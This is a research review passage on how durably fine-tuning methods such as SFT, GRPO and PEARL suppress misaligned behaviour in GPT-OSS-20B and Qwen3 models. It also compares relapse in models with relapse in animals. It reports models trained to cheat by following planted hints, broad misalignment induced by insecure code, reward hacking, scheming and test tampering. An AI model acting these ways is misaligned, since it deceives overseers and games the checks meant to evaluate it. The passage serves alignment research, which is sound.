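In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to misbehave, so that they knew what they were trying to suppress. They then compared several treatments by training the treated models further.

GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat after training on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which had planted hints. A hint might state that a researcher at MIT had given (E) as the answer when (E) was wrong. The model learned to notice the hint partway through its reasoning and choose the planted answer. Among questions the model answered correctly without a hint, He and colleagues measured how often adding one switched its answer to the planted one. Training raised this cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

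The other model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. Its misbehavior did not depend on any particular cue.

He and colleagues tried to suppress the cheating in four main ways:

- **SFT** trained the model on 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.
- **GRPO** used the same questions and sampled four answers to each. The right answer scored +1, the planted answer −1 and any other answer −0.2.
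- **Gradient ascent** lowered the probability of the original cheating examples, while ordinary training on questions without hints protected the model's other abilities.
- **PEARL**, their own method, added rollouts to GRPO that start partway through a cheating answer.

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a problem that PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) addresses. Before training, the developer saves cheating answers from the misbehaving model. During training, PEARL cuts a saved answer at a random point in its first 256 tokens, and the current model writes several continuations. Only the continuations earn rewards and affect the weights, and GRPO compares each continuation only with others that share the same opening. Training therefore continues to teach the model to recover from bad openings even after it stops producing them.

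The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate, averaged over three runs. The last three columns are separate tests that each start from the treated model.

| Treatment | Right after treatment | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

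Gradient ascent left a cheating rate of 44.7% and made the model's answers less coherent.

SFT and GRPO suppressed cheating almost equally well at first, and it came back almost equally fast after both. PEARL's effect lasted better, though after 2,000 examples the cheating rate was not far below the original model's 26.1%. Even training on unrelated reasoning problems, with no cheating in the data, roughly doubled the rate after every treatment.

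PEARL seems to help because it samples and scores the model's own recoveries from bad openings. Showing the model those openings doesn't explain the advantage by itself. When He et al. used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model a fixed recovery from the same openings, it reached 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than with ordinary SFT.

### Relearning broad misalignment

The treatments differed more when the behavior was broad. No cue marked the bad behavior, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety questions with answers by Claude Opus 4.6, and the reward for GRPO and PEARL was an alignment score from GPT-4o-mini. GRPO and PEARL started from a model that had already been through a short round of SFT. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code.

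| Starting model | 0 examples | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.43 | 9.33 | 11.50 | 16.23 |
| SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

Suppression lasted much better with GRPO than with SFT here, although the two started from similar rates. Training on unrelated reasoning problems did not bring back the misalignment after any of these three treatments.

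The first row appears to show the original model learning from insecure code for the first time. If so, every treated model relearned the behavior more slowly than the original learned it. The standard in the first section is that relearning should take about as long as learning from scratch. By that standard, the treatments did more than hide the misalignment. But the safety examples might have made even a model that had never misbehaved harder to corrupt. A fair test would give the original model the same safety training before training it on insecure code.

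GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and judged the results, so a model could have done well by learning what that judge scored well. He et al. checked this with three other judges. All three ranked PEARL first, GRPO second and SFT third after 18,000 examples, but the gap between GRPO and SFT varied. One judge put GRPO at 6.5% and SFT at 13.3%, while another put them at 13.3% and 17.1%. The ranking also held on 48 questions not used in training, with PEARL at 2.0%, GRPO at 5.9% and SFT at 10.4%.

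Other experiments suggest that results on emergent misalignment can depend on small details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by holding selected internal features in place during fine-tuning. The misalignment still emerged with longer fine-tuning, even when all the later layers were frozen, so it must have arisen through other changes in the layers that were still being trained.

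### What the comparison leaves open

The ranking of the treatments changed with the model. When Qwen3-4B learned to cheat in the same way, GRPO alone failed to suppress the cheating. The model followed hints 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary questions dropped to 25.1%. GRPO probably failed because the model cheated in nearly all of its answers at first, so the answers in a group often had equal scores and gave GRPO no difference to learn from. A short round of SFT before GRPO reduced the cheating rate to 1.3%.

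PEARL reduced cheating in Qwen3-4B to 1.6%, and SFT reduced it to 3.9%. After 500 cheating examples, the rate was about 7.5% with both methods, but after 2,000 it was lower with SFT. He and colleagues suggest that SFT works well when the developer can write examples that directly target the cue. That is plausible, but the same examples gave SFT no such advantage in GPT-OSS-20B.

The experiment also can't show whether a negative score makes suppression last longer than a zero. If every sampled answer is either right or planted, GRPO treats scores of +1 and −1 the same as 1 and 0. But other wrong answers score −0.2, and this does affect training. In a group with three planted answers and one unrelated wrong answer, the unrelated answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place. GRPO can therefore teach the model to give other wrong answers. PEARL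 dropped unrelated wrong answers from the update, so it differed from GRPO in its rewards as well as in its starting points.

SFT and GRPO differ in their training data as well as in their use of negative scores. SFT taught the model to imitate GPT-5's reasoning or Claude's safety answers, while GRPO trained it on its own outputs. In a smaller test of broad misalignment on Qwen3-8B, GRPO and a variant called SFT-Self both kept misalignment to about 2% or less. If SFT-Self trained the model on its own answers, as the name suggests, on-policy data may explain some of GRPO's durability. GRPO's results for broad misalignment in GPT-OSS-20B also reflect the SFT that preceded it. Without that SFT, GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt did even better, with misalignment rising from 0.25% to 3.22% after 18,000 examples.

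PEARL also used up to three times as many rollouts as GRPO. To control for this, He and colleagues gave both methods 24 rollouts per prompt in the broad test. After 18,000 examples, GRPO reached 1.50% and PEARL 0.12%, so the extra sampling explains only part of the gap. They did not report the same check for the cheating model.

### Later training with other goals

A model is more likely to go through ordinary further training than training on deliberately bad examples. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of ordinary further training on models that had been trained against scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's). According to Khursheed and colleagues, the benefit of the anti-scheming training shrank "only slightly" under further reinforcement learning for capabilities.

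That result is consistent with what Khursheed and colleagues saw when rewards opposed the model's character, because reinforcement learning on hard but honest tasks doesn't necessarily reward scheming. Whether training is neutral or opposes the model's character may matter more than the amount of training. Neutral training can still do harm, though. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which capabilities training erased some effects of earlier alignment training, and the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B doubled after training on unrelated reasoning examples.

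The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data remain the strongest case of resistance to deliberate retraining. But those models lacked facts, whereas a coding model already knows how to tamper with tests.

### How relapse in models compares with relapse in animals

Renewal, the return of a response in a different setting, has the clearest counterpart in language models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack in one setting and then had safety training in another still misbehaved on tasks closer to the first. Rats similarly resume pressing a lever in the chamber where pressing earned food. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* notes that exposure therapy for fear is also less effective after a change of context.

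Training on mixtures of insecure code and chat matches a renewal experiment less closely, because the model saw the good and bad examples together, with no later period of suppression. It is more like giving a rat food for pressing a lever in one chamber but never in another, so that it learns to press only in the first. When Dubiński and colleagues put the benign training second, as in a renewal experiment, only 0.41% of answers with the coding template were misaligned.

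In these experiments, suppressed behavior also returned with less of a cue in rats than in models. Rats trained and extinguished in the same chamber pressed more in an unfamiliar one, so leaving the place of extinction was enough to bring the behavior back. Most of the models behaved well on questions unlike anything in their benign training data, and misbehaved mainly when the prompt shared something with the bad examples or the inoculation prompt.

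Reactivating a suppressed behavior by further fine-tuning corresponds to reacquisition in animals, but the results differ. Rats relearned faster after extinction than they had first learned, and at about the original pace after punishment. In the broad misalignment test, models relearned more slowly than the original model had learned, after every treatment in the table. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduced faster relearning in a small neural network that learned to associate pairs of stimuli, so the effect isn't unique to animals. Faster relearning may depend on the learning rule and on what the suppression changed.

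Rats and models also relearn differently. A rat has to press the lever again to discover that food has returned. He and colleagues trained their models on written examples of the bad behavior, and such training can reinforce the behavior even if the model would never produce it on its own. A closer equivalent to the rat experiment would be to suppress test tampering, remove the monitor and resume reinforcement learning with tampering rewarded. A model that almost never tampered might then take a long time to rediscover it. In the broad test, the training examples contained only insecure code, so the behavior that returned was a side effect of the training, whereas the rats relearned the response that had earned them food.

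Spontaneous recovery, the return of a response after a period of rest, has no counterpart in a model with fixed weights. The same prompt and sampling settings give the same probabilities after a week or a year. Time can matter only if it changes the input, as when the prompt includes the date. If the behavior returned because of such a change, that would be a form of renewal.

A model can also form temporary associations while it reads a prompt, without any change to its weights. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, looked for spontaneous recovery of these associations in linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of its input. One version of linear attention follows the same equation as the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning, in which extinction erases the association. Qiao proved that an extinguished association can't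 recover in a single memory of this kind if the items that follow are unrelated to it. Qiao also found no recovery in trained models with several layers.

The analogy with animal experiments is weakest for penalties. A punished rat usually still gets its food, but a model that gives a planted answer gets a score of −1 instead of the reward. Marchant and colleagues treat the continued food as a key difference between punishment and extinction. The model's penalty is closer to the early experiments by Estes, who shocked rats after their food had stopped.

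Wong and colleagues subtracted 3 points from the reward for a caught hack. This resembles giving a rat food and then a shock, but the model's update depends only on the total. Broomer and Bouton think punished rats learn to hold back while the reward is still coming, which a model can't learn to do when it receives only one number for each rollout.
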